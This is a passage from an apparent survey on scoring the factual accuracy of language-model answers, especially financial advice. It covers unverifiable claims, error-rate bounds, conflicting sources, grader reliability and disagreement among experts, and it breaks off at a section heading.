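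The conclusion is plausible, but 68% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary legal questions. Zhou and colleagues kept closed questions from their sources only if six models had failed them on all four attempts. On questions that hard, a larger share of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. The measure is also sensitive to false alarms, because one flag out of 19 is enough to count an attempt as flawed. A grader that wrongly flagged each kind of error 5% of the time, independently, would report a substantive error in 62% of flawless attempts. If false alarms made up a good part of the total, that would explain why the results for very different systems fall in a narrow range. The narrow range could also mean, as Zhou and colleagues believe, that stronger models do not fix this problem.

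Their list of hallucinations also includes ignoring an exception to a rule and dropping a material fact. By that definition, failing to mention rent and council tax would count as a hallucination, but a grader that checks only the claims in the answer would miss it. The 68% covers only objective questions, whose final answers can be checked against an answer key. To grade the advice to the customer with several debts, someone would first have to decide which order of payment is correct.

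## How should a claim that cannot be verified be scored?

Suppose a customer asks whether a company's dividend is safe. The model replies that, according to people close to the company, its banks have privately agreed to renew its loans. The annual report does not mention an agreement, and a web search finds nothing, which is likely whether or not a private agreement exists. The grader can't confirm or refute the claim but still has to decide how to record it. It can count the claim as a hallucination, leave it out of the calculation, count it as acceptable, or report it in a separate category.

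### The case for each rule

Counting an unverifiable claim as a hallucination makes most sense when the answer is supposed to rest on one document, because a claim from elsewhere then fails the task even if it is true. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the model, which made the claim. It works less well when the evidence has gaps, because the model then loses marks for them.

Gaps in the reference source are the best reason to leave undecided claims out of the score. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked a random sample against Wikipedia. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The model started from one article and followed its own links outwards. Between two and six links from the starting article, the undecided share rose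 from 14% to 43%, while the refuted share stayed at about 1%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the undecided share rose because the evidence ran out, not because the model became less accurate. If they are right, the 97.1% precision they get by leaving out undecided claims is a fairer figure than 68.4%.

But leaving out undecided claims assumes they are about as accurate as the rest, which is doubtful. Fan and colleagues found that models were especially likely to invent details about real but obscure subjects, which Wikipedia covers least. Leaving out these claims also rewards a model for saying things nobody can check, such as that the banks have made a private agreement.

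Accepting undecided claims is reasonable when the reference was never meant to be complete, as with the short reference answers that Valjakka and colleagues used. For advice, this rule is even easier to exploit than leaving the claims out, because accepted claims count toward the total and so lower the error rate.

Reporting undecided claims separately keeps all the information and lets readers apply a different rule. However, graders must then tell refuted claims from undecided ones, which they do not always do well. When a person rechecked 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts in *LLMpedia*, 33 of each kind, the number of refuted claims fell from 33 to 24. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore agreed with people on 84% of claims, but they counted undecided claims as unsupported, so the 84% doesn't show whether VeriScore can tell refuted claims from undecided ones.

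Some evaluators give unverifiable claims an intermediate score. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count an undecidable claim as half an error when they look for prompts that cause hallucinations. *Nomad* (2026) describes a scheme for scoring research reports in which a claim gets 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the grader cannot retrieve the cited source. Each weight amounts to a guess about how many undecided claims are false, even though it looks neutral.

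### JSFactCheckBench

JSFactCheckBench, a benchmark with carefully documented labels, shows how much depends on that guess. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* and based it on 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. They collected two answers to each question, drawing on eleven language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators judged every claim.

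Each label applies as of a reference time, normally the day the researchers collected the evidence. Without a date, nobody could tell later whether a label was wrong or just out of date. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, as can most advice about tax. One question was whether Japan would abolish its ¥1.1 million gift-tax exemption from 2024. A model replied that no such decision had been announced, and the annotators marked this as supported as of February 15, 2026. The answering models date from 2023 and 2024, so some of the refuted claims may have been true when the models were trained. Counting these claims as errors is fair to a customer who needs the current rule, but the totals can't be used to judge current models.

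The annotators could use only sources from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, including government bodies, universities, newspapers, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia repeatedly cites on topics such as politics and disasters. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have given away the verdict. They gave the annotators up to ten pages per claim, and only two claims had no pages. "Not enough evidence" therefore nearly always means that the annotators had pages to read but could not settle the claim from them. A more thorough search would probably settle some of these claims, because this one left out PDF files, the usual format for annual reports and many official documents.

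The annotators also recorded how important each claim was to answering the question. For example, when someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "it is generally free" answers the question, while a remark about hospital fees is supplementary.

| Label | Answers the question | Supplementary | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
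| Not enough evidence | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Cannot be judged true or false | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

The last label covers value judgments, hypothetical statements, the model's remarks about itself, and vague evaluations such as "a large budget". An adviser's recommendation would usually get this label too.

A claim's importance makes almost no difference to the error rate. Of the claims that could be judged, the annotators refuted 15.2% of those that answer the question and 15.1% of the supplementary ones. Importance has more effect on the accuracy of automatic graders. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the page that the annotators had used, and all six were less accurate on claims that answer the question. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged 67% of these correctly, compared with 77% of the supplementary claims.

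Showing a grader more context can also lead it to label fewer claims as undecided. The small open model LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim, the date and the deciding passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and the full answer, even though its instructions were to judge the claim alone.

### From one rate to a range

The same counts give very different error rates, depending on what happens to the 559 undecided claims.

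| Treatment of the undecided claims | Calculation | Error rate | Share of them assumed false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, as are the 175 that cannot be judged | 250 / 1,913 | 13.1% | none |
| Acceptable | 250 / 1,738 | 14.4% | none |
| Left out | 250 / 1,179 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Half an error each | 529.5 / 1,738 | 30.5% | 50% |
| Errors | 809 / 1,738 | 46.5% | all |

To see where the last column comes from, let $N$ be the number of claims that can be true or false, $r$ the number refuted, $u$ the number undecided and $q$ the unknown share of undecided claims that are false. The true error rate $\theta$ is

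$$\theta = \frac{r + qu}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{r}{N} \le \theta \le \frac{r+u}{N}$$

Each rule amounts to choosing a value of $q$. Even leaving out the undecided claims does this, because it gives the same result as assuming that they are false as often as the decided ones.

If the annotators' other labels are right, the evidence shows only that between 14.4% and 46.5% of the judgeable claims are false. This range is a worst-case bound for missing outcomes, based on the work of the economist Charles Manski. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to comparisons between ranking systems. The range is $u/N$ wide, or 32 percentage points. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not narrow it, because it comes from missing evidence rather than chance.

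Settling a random sample of the undecided claims would narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose specialists investigate 100 of the 559 and find that 60 are true and 20 are false, with 20 still open. Then $q$, the share of undecided claims that are false, is between 20% and 40%, and the error rate is between about 21% and 27%, give or take sampling error. The original labels cost about $7.50 per claim. Even at ten times that price, checking 100 claims would cost $7,500.

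Bounds also show when a ranking is premature. One model is certain to have the lower error rate only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound. Suppose two models each make 100 claims about pensions. Model A has 5 refuted and 30 undecided, so its error rate is between 5% and 35%. Model B has 10 refuted and 5 undecided, so its error rate is between 10% and 15%. The ranking depends on the scoring rule, since A comes first if undecided claims are accepted and B comes first if they are counted as errors. If the same fraction $q$ of undecided claims are errors for both models, they tie when $5 + 30q = 10 + 5q$, which gives $q = 0.2$.

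Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger model had a smaller share of unsupported claims but a larger share of undecidable ones. Their ranking gives credit only for supported claims, so the larger model scored lower, at 68.6% against 70.1% on the hardest prompts. Much of the difference came from the larger model's frequent use of words such as "solid" and "well-known", which are not really hallucinations.

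Saeed and Razniewski compare their own encyclopedia, LLMpedia, with Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. When checked against Wikipedia, 0.8% of LLMpedia's claims were refuted and 13.3% were undecided, so the share that is false lies between 0.8% and 14.1%. For Grokipedia, the range is 1.8% to 20.9%. LLMpedia scores better under any rule that treats undecided claims the same way for both, and Saeed and Razniewski call it more factual. But the undecided claims may not be equally reliable, because LLMpedia's come from a small model's memory, while Grokipedia seems to draw on retrieved text. If all of Grokipedia's undecided claims were true, it would be more accurate than LLMpedia if at least 8% of LLMpedia's undecided claims were false.

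The choice of scoring rule sometimes makes little difference. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims made in answer to general questions, of which 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if only the hallucinated claims count and 9.1% if the unverifiable ones count too, a range narrow enough for most purposes. The strict rule is the best choice for the main figure when a test is limited to one document, but reports on open-ended advice should probably include both bounds.

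### Missing evidence and opinions

Bounds make sense only for claims that have a truth value, so someone has to separate claims that lack evidence from opinions. People do this inconsistently. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) took 227 turns from four existing collections of conversations, each paired with a supporting document. A model split the turns into claims, and three linguistics students corrected and labelled them. The students disagreed with the original labels on 60 turns (26.4%). In 52 of these, they found something unverifiable in a turn that the original annotators had accepted: an unsupported or contradicted factual claim in 34, and a subjective or uncertain statement in 18.

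Lewis and colleagues suggest that the earlier annotators often mistook unverifiable opinions for correct facts. They acknowledge that the procedure may have made the students stricter. This seems likely, since someone who reads claims one at a time will overlook fewer of them.

The students labelled 888 claims. The document or the earlier conversation supported 418 of them and contradicted 8. Another 213 lacked evidence, 227 were opinions or personal experiences, and 22 were admissions of ignorance or refusals. The hallucination rate is 0.9% if only contradicted claims count as hallucinations, and 52.9% if every claim without support does. For factual claims alone, the same two rules give 1.3% and 34.6%.

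Unverified factual claims and opinions need different treatment. More searching could settle whether the Cleveland Guardians are the only baseball team in Ohio, one of the examples in *VISTA*, but not whether Monet is the best painter. A grader can still check opinions for consistency. If a model calls some shares suitable for a cautious investor in its first answer and too risky for the same person in its third, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if a grader cannot verify either. Lewis and colleagues keep opinions on record so that later contradictions will show up. On a separate set of conversations, GPT-5 caught 15% of self-contradictions when it worked from the stored claims, but 86% when it could also read the whole conversation.

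### Judging plausibility without evidence

An evaluator could ask a strong model how plausible an undecided claim sounds. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a benchmark called RFC-Bench. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 make small changes to paragraphs of financial news, such as reversing the direction of a claim, altering a number, exaggerating the tone or substituting a different cause. After expert review, 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs remained.

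When 14 models classified single paragraphs as true or false, none was right more than 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. With worked examples in the prompt, the best score was still below 60%. When the models were given both the original paragraph and the altered version, the best of them identified the kind of change about 97% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models accept plausible text too readily. This may be true, but the two tasks differ. In the second, the model is told that one paragraph is false and only has to choose among four kinds of change. The first task may have no solution. If someone changes revenue growth from 8% to 28%, the rest of the paragraph may reveal nothing, and a perfect reader who did not know the company would do no better than chance. The right answer would be "cannot tell", but the benchmark accepts only "true" or "false". A grader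 that cannot verify a claim should leave it undecided, because a guess would add noise and make the bounds look narrower than they are.

The models' mistakes also followed a pattern. They often rejected statements about the future, such as a report projecting a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings, because nobody had verified them. Yet they accepted invented figures for McDonald's in a story written in the style of Reuters.

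### Forecasts

A forecast such as "The dividend will stay in place next year" cannot be verified when it is made, but an evaluator can score it once the outcome is known. If the model gave a probability $p$, a common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gave the dividend an 80% chance of staying in place scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. A flat statement that it will stay in place amounts to $p = 1$, which scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

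The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event's real chance is $c$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected score is $c(1-p)^2 + (1-c)p^2$, which is lowest when $p = c$. One outcome is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because an event correctly given an 80% chance still doesn't happen one time in five. The evaluator needs many forecasts, preferably about unrelated companies, and must ensure that the model had no access to the outcomes when it made them.

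Until the outcome is known, the grader can judge only the forecast's stated basis and its confidence. It can check whether the model presented the statement as a forecast, whether the figures behind it match the filing, whether the model named the assumptions that matter most, and whether the confidence fits the evidence. "The dividend will certainly survive" is a poor forecast if the company must repay $1.1 billion next year and has not arranged the money, even if the dividend survives. These checks belong in a separate score. A forecast with accurate inputs and suitable caution is not a hallucination, but it is too early to call it factually correct.

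Benchmarks differ on whether conditional forecasts can be verified. The grading prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a claim of the form "if X happened, Y would occur" as verifiable, whereas Niwa and colleagues class hypothetical conditionals as impossible to judge. Both rules are too broad for finance. If a filing shows $1.1 billion of floating-rate debt, a grader can check the claim "If interest rates rise by one point, the company will pay $11 million more a year" mostly by arithmetic. But "If interest rates rise, the shares will fall" is a prediction about how other investors will react, which the grader can't verify from the filing.

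To score a forecast later, the evaluator has to store it with its date, its probability, and the event and deadline that will decide it. Many forecasts in ordinary advice lack these details. "The company should do well in the long run" has no deadline and no definition of doing well, so waiting will not make it easier to score.

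## How should an answer be scored when the sources disagree?

Suppose a customer asks how much profit a retailer made last year, and a search returns four documents. The company's annual report gives $300 million, and two news articles repeat that figure. An amended report, which the company filed after finding an accounting error, gives $240 million. Under the usual rule, a claim passes if any document supports it, so both figures pass. An answer that stated both in different paragraphs would get a perfect score.

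*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in methods such as FActScore, which treat all the documents as a single source. In its example, each of an answer's six claims has support from at least one document, so FActScore would score the answer 1.0, even though other documents contradict four of the claims. FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, and that assumption fails for a page of search results.

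The simplest solution is to leave such questions out. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of what models know from memory, first dropped 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, then another 44 whose numerical answers differed by more than 5% between sources. Together these were about 12% of the 1,218 questions.

In finance, this would remove many ordinary questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examined 38 questions on which a search agent had scored zero. The agent reliably found the right company but gave the wrong figure, often because the original filing, the amended filing, the company's adjusted figures and financial data websites all differed. One company's loss per share was $0.12 in the filing and $30.92 on the web, a gap the paper attributes to changes in the number of shares.

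### Five reasons for disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Its benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries with about nine search results each. Two annotators independently labelled the reason for any disagreement among the sources and settled their differences by discussion, and a third reviewed the agreed labels. The last column of the table applies these categories of disagreement to finance.

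| Category | Queries | Expected response | Financial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without raising doubts | One article gives revenue as $4.21 billion, another as $4.2 billion |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | Profit under standard accounting rules and the company's adjusted profit |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | One analyst recommends buying the shares, another selling |
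| Outdated information | 62 | Give the latest answer, perhaps mentioning the older one | A profit figure and its later restatement |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the unreliable source | A website that misplaces a decimal point |

The annotators distinguished complementary information from conflict by asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. Someone could accept both profit figures, but not both analysts' recommendations.

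Luo and colleagues warn that neither profit figure can substitute for the other, and that companies with similarly named adjusted measures may adjust for different things. When an answer combines the two figures, a grader should therefore check that it labels each one and follows the company's own definition. If a profit has been restated, the newer figure is normally the right one, but a customer who asks what the company told investors at the time needs the old one.

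A benchmark that stores only one answer per question can't handle such cases. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) includes 173 questions about company filings that have at least two correct answers. For example, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. For each question, the researchers chose one reading as the user's intended meaning and another as the default that a non-expert might assume. Given the relevant passages, GPT-4o matched the default answer 37.0% of the time and the intended one 12.1% of the time.

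Wang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with a single stored answer would have overstated GPT-4o's accuracy threefold. The size of the gap is partly built in, because they discarded any question on which a model reached the intended answer at least twice in ten attempts. Even so, identical outputs scored 12% or 37% depending on which of two correct figures counted as right. Five models that were told which reading the user meant answered correctly at least 90% of the time, so they could find the figures. (The researchers' list of ambiguities includes original and restated filings, but none of the 173 questions is mainly about that.)

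### How models respond to conflicting sources

When Cattan and colleagues gave models only the query and the search results, the models responded in the expected way 59% to 68% of the time. Yet the sources supported more than 90% of their sentences. A model can therefore score high on faithfulness while presenting one side of a dispute as settled. Telling the models the correct category raised the share of expected responses to 88% to 91%. Having them predict the category first raised that share by only about nine points on average, since even the best model predicted the category correctly just 65.3% of the time.

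Contested questions were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, responded as expected to 36% of them. It typically failed by giving only one viewpoint or heavily favouring one. When the model predicted the question's category first, the share of expected responses rose to 73%. But on questions where the sources agreed, the share fell from 78% to 75%, and to 71% when the model predicted the category and answered in a single step. Models often hedged on these questions when they should have answered plainly.

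In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right category 70.0% of the time. Only four of these queries involved misinformation, so the researchers planted a false answer in one search result for each of 96 queries without a conflict. The model labelled 52.1% of these 96 as misinformation.

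Removing all publication dates made no measurable difference. Khatri and colleagues suggest that models recognise old pages from phrases such as "former" or "as of". The result may not apply to company filings, because an annual report can't mention an amendment the company has not yet made. A model comparing two versions of a filing probably needs the date or the word "amended".

Their rerun also shows how much these scores depend on the grader. Without any category, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded as expected 87.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% in the original study. They attribute the increase to a more generous grader. Predicting the category first raised the figure by 3.7 points with their main grader but lowered it by 1.5 points with a second one. The 36% for contested questions may therefore reflect a strict grader as well as a one-sided model.

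### ConflictScore, step by step

ConflictScore, a measure by Liu and colleagues, uses a language model to split the answer into claims. For each claim, the model labels every document separately as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it.

Two formulas then combine the labels. For an answer with $n$ claims, let $D_i^+$ be the set of documents that support claim $i$ and $D_i^-$ the set that contradict it. The count measure is the share of claims with at least one document on each side:

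$$\text{CS-C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|D_i^+| > 0 \ \text{and}\ |D_i^-| > 0\,\big]$$

The ratio measure takes the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, and averages it over the claims:

$$\text{CS-R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i^-|}{|D_i^+| + |D_i^-|}$$

Lower scores are better on both measures. In the six-claim example, four claims have some documents that support them and others that contradict them, so the count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. In another example, an answer makes a single claim that one document supports and five contradict. Its count score is 1 and its ratio score is 5/6, or 0.83.

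To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims adapted from existing datasets, of which 1,280 have conflicting evidence. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, F1 was 0.939. Gemini caught 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2% of the other claims. But 934 of the 1,013 claims without a conflict were easy, since each came with one supporting document and two documents about something else. The other 79 came from real web searches on contested questions. Gemini wrongly flagged about 16% of those, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 29%.

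The researchers also examined 50 of the grader's errors, about a third of the total, and traced 28 to faulty labels in the original datasets, such as answers that had gone out of date. In another 11 cases, a document contradicted itself. If the sample is representative, the grader's true accuracy is about 97% rather than 93%. However, checking only the cases where the grader and the label disagree can only raise the score, because it misses cases where both are wrong.

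Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics, using pages that disagreed. The table gives the count measure under three sets of instructions.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules on hedging and attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

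They conclude that models often commit to one side even when told not to. The problem looks milder by the ratio measure, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.19. For GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, the ratio was 0.146. If 51.3% of claims had documents on both sides, on average at most 28% of the relevant documents contradicted such a claim, so many of these claims may have fairly stated the majority view.

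Claim splitting may also explain why the detailed rules helped so little. A sentence such as "one study found a benefit and another found none" is balanced, but a grader may split it into two one-sided claims and count a conflict in each.

### False balance, copies and hedges

The retailer's profit shows what the two measures reward. The table assumes that the grader applies the partial-support rule literally.

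| Claim | Documents for | Documents against | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit was $300 million | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Profit was $240 million | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The company first reported $300 million, then restated it as $240 million | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit was between $200 million and $400 million | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit was $500 million | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The most helpful answer, in the third row, gets a perfect score, as Liu and colleagues intended. But so does the vague range below it, which tells the customer very little. The partial-support rule makes hedging even easier, because a document needs to support only one part of a hedged claim. Removing the rule barely changed detection on 100 ConflictBench examples (F1 went from 0.938 to 0.945), but this is weak evidence that the rule is harmless, because the benchmark's claims seem to be mostly short single statements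 with few hedges for the rule to affect.

The invented figure in the last row also gets a perfect count score, because every document contradicts it and none supports it. An evaluator who uses the count measure therefore still needs to check whether the documents support a claim. The correct current figure scores badly on the ratio measure because two journalists copied the old figure from the annual report. Their articles add no evidence to that report, but each counts as much as the amended report.

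The count measure also gets worse as the search returns more documents. Suppose a claim is true and each relevant document has an independent 5% chance of contradicting it by mistake. With ten documents, the chance that at least one contradicts it is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With twenty, the chance rises to 64%, while the ratio measure stays at about 5% on average.

A model trained to lower its count score would therefore learn to mention disagreement whenever even one page disagrees. This is false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as a serious rival to a well-supported one. If one forum post has the wrong date for a tax deadline, a customer who reads that sources disagree is worse off than one who is told the correct date.

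The opposite mistake is to follow the majority. Liu and colleagues fed detected conflicts back to the models and had them answer again, which raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA from 84.9% to 89.0%. But in one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer after looking again at several official-seeming pages.

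### Weighting and restricting the sources

Liu and colleagues accept that their measure treats all documents equally and suggest weighting them by reliability. Each document would then contribute its weight to the ratio instead of 1. If the amended report has a weight of 10 and the other three documents have a weight of 1 each, the ratio for $240 million falls from 0.75 to 3/13, or 0.23, and the ratio for $300 million rises to 0.77.

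Weighting the sources requires someone to judge how reliable each one is without already knowing the answer. The weights must also depend on the claim. A company's filing is the best source for its reported profit but a poor one for judging whether its shares are overpriced.

Letting a language model set the weights is risky. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. However, repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. Extra training removed up to 79.2% of this repetition effect while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Because the facts were fictional, the experiment could not test whether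 favouring the preferred sources leads to more accurate answers.

Another option is to count copies once, which is worth doing because copies are common. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, all of which an automatic check had passed as correct. Of these, 33.2% relied on several web pages that traced back to a single origin. To count by origin, the grader has to trace each page's origin, which is difficult when an article doesn't name its source. Counting this way also doesn't settle which source is right. In the retailer's case, it leaves one report supporting each figure, so both figures have a ratio of 0.5.

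A ranking of sources can break such a tie. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering financial questions, tells its model to use the figure from the more authoritative source. The model should decline only if the evidence does not answer the question or if two equally authoritative sources flatly disagree. If a table gives 6.27% and a chart seems to show about 7%, the model should just state 6.27%. This works well for figures if the ranking accounts for dates. The original and amended reports are both company filings, so ranking by document type alone would make the model decline a question with a clear answer.

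An evaluator can also exclude weak sources from the start, as JSFactCheckBench does with its list of approved domains. This keeps out a forum post with the wrong tax deadline, but it also keeps out any important information that appears only on an excluded site. If an independent blogger noticed a retailer's accounting error before the company admitted it, the blogger's post would not count as evidence.

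None of these methods resolves a disagreement between two credible analysts who have each done their own research. The grader can only check whether the answer accurately reports both views and the reasons for them.

### When the documents cannot support an answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer, and small models are bad at recognising when. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 736 examples. In 128 of these, the documents could not support any answer. It scored refusals with F1, counting a refusal as correct only on these 128 examples.

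Without extra training, no model scored above 0.429 under any of three standard prompts. A program that refused everything would have scored 0.30. With the shortest prompt, the models almost never refused and scored 0.031 or less. Mishra and colleagues then trained each model on several hundred examples in which the answer follows a written assessment of each document and of how the documents conflict. After this training, every model scored at least 0.826.

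The improvement is large, but many of the refusal examples used for training came from the same earlier dataset as those in the test, so the models may have partly learned what such examples look like. Prompting can also score above 0.429. Mistral 7B reached 0.525 when its prompt included worked examples, and stronger current models might score higher still.

Mishra and colleagues point out that a model can often still give a properly qualified answer when its sources disagree. These results do not mean that it should refuse whenever sources conflict, because the 128 examples lack sufficient evidence, which is different from having evidence on both sides. A model that refused to state the retailer's profit, for example, would withhold something it could easily explain.

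### Graders that look for missed conflicts

A grader that sees only the answer can't tell whether the model ignored a document that contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the grader everything the search returned, and have it make up to six checks in order:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Those documents have independent origins.
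4. The answer acknowledges any conflict among the documents.
5. It does not overstate the agreement or, if there is a conflict, it attributes each position to its source.
6. If there is a conflict, it weighs the sources' authority, dates and internal consistency.

The grader stops at the first failure, and 112 of the 256 Yuanbao answers failed before the fourth check, which tests for missed conflicts. Of the 144 answers that reached it, 32 missed a conflict. That is 22% of the answers tested for missed conflicts, but 12.5% of all 256. Only five answers acknowledged a conflict and passed every check.

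To test graders, Zhao and colleagues rewrote answers to fail at a chosen check or to pass them all, producing 1,160 examples. Graders without special training identified the exact outcome between 22% and 87% of the time. More reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy, as when GPT-OSS 20B fell from 53% to 42% after its reasoning effort went from medium to high. Training raised the accuracy of a model with only 4 billion parameters from 38% to 84%, and its F1 on the conflict check, averaged over the three possible verdicts, was 0.847. The researchers kept an example only if at least one strong model reproduced the intended verdict and human experts agreed, so the test probably contains few borderline cases.

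They also used this small grader to train a model that writes answers. According to a separate grader, the share of answers that passed the conflict check rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. The experiment did not measure whether the answers became more accurate.

The second and third checks are also unsuitable for some financial questions. The amended report is enough to establish the retailer's restated profit, but an answer that cites it alone fails the second check. If the answer also cites a news article that took the figure from the report, it passes the second check but fails the third. A correct and honest answer may therefore have no way to pass both.

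## How can advice be scored when qualified experts disagree?

Suppose a retired customer asks whether to keep shares in a company that has to repay $1.1 billion of debt next year. Two qualified advisers have read the company's annual report. One recommends keeping the shares, and the other recommends selling half. A benchmark that uses the first adviser's answer as the correct one will mark down the second adviser and every model that agrees with the second.

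The right response depends on why the advisers disagree. One may have carelessly missed the note about the debt. The question may be ambiguous, since "keep" could mean for a year or for life. Or the advisers may apply different standards, such as how much risk a retired person should take or how much evidence it takes to call a dividend safe.

Collecting more opinions and taking the majority view only removes careless errors. If five advisers each independently make such errors on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if 60% of advisers would keep the shares because they worry less about losses, asking 500 instead of five only gives a more precise estimate of that 60%, and the majority label still leaves out the view of the other 40%.

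### Separating mistakes from reasonable disagreement

Real labels mix these causes. In *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), five people checked 560 claims from model-written answers about news stories against the articles. Four were freelancers who had passed a screening test, and the fifth was one of the researchers. They labelled each claim and could mark themselves as uncertain.

Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among annotators, was 0.49 overall. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which no annotator was unsure, and 0.38 for the rest. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements, they traced some to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. Their instructions give "India is larger than China" as an example of an ambiguous claim, since it may be true of population but is false of land area. Rewriting that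 claim to specify population or land area would settle it in a way that adding annotators would not.

Asking annotators whether they are unsure takes almost no effort and seems to find many of the hard cases, but it doesn't separate them cleanly from the rest. An annotator who overlooks a passage probably feels quite sure, and annotators who all felt confident still disagreed a good deal, with an alpha of 0.68.

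The final labels followed the freelancers' majority for 81% of claims. For the rest, Metropolitansky and Larson used the researcher's label, because the freelancers lacked the necessary articles, had made a mistake or had not produced a majority. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but where two readings were reasonable, it picks one. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that future studies also publish how the labels were distributed.

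### Experts with different standards

These annotators were checking news, which didn't require professional expertise. Scoring business ideas is closer to giving advice, because nobody yet knows which ideas will succeed. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), specialists scored about 300 model-written product ideas, each based on a patent. They had at least five years' experience in the relevant field and followed the same written guide.

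Even so, their agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. For ideas about language technology, alpha was 0.48 on market size but −0.23, worse than chance, on whether customers needed the product.

Hirota and colleagues tested whether the experts were inconsistent or just different from one another. They had language models predict an expert's score for a new idea from examples of earlier scores. The predictions were usually closer when the examples came from the same expert than when they came from colleagues. If the experts had scored at random, their own earlier scores would have been no more useful than their colleagues'.

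Part of this consistency may reflect only how strict each expert is, since a model can learn that an expert rarely gives top marks without learning why. But the model also did better with an expert's own examples on coarser measures of which ideas that expert favoured. On one of these measures, it scored 0.714 for technical validity with the expert's own examples and 0.594 with other people's.

Hirota and colleagues also found more agreement about which ideas were above average than about exact scores. But they measured the overlap between two experts' selections without correcting for chance. Two people who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33, and at least one of the reported figures is no higher than that.

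When financial advisers disagree, an evaluator could report a separate score for each standard they apply. A model might satisfy cautious advisers 70% of the time and advisers who prioritize income 50% of the time, and customers could use the score that fits their own priorities. But a grader fitted to one adviser's judgments would also reproduce that adviser's bad habits, and its scores could not show which adviser was right.

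### Letting experts accept more than one label

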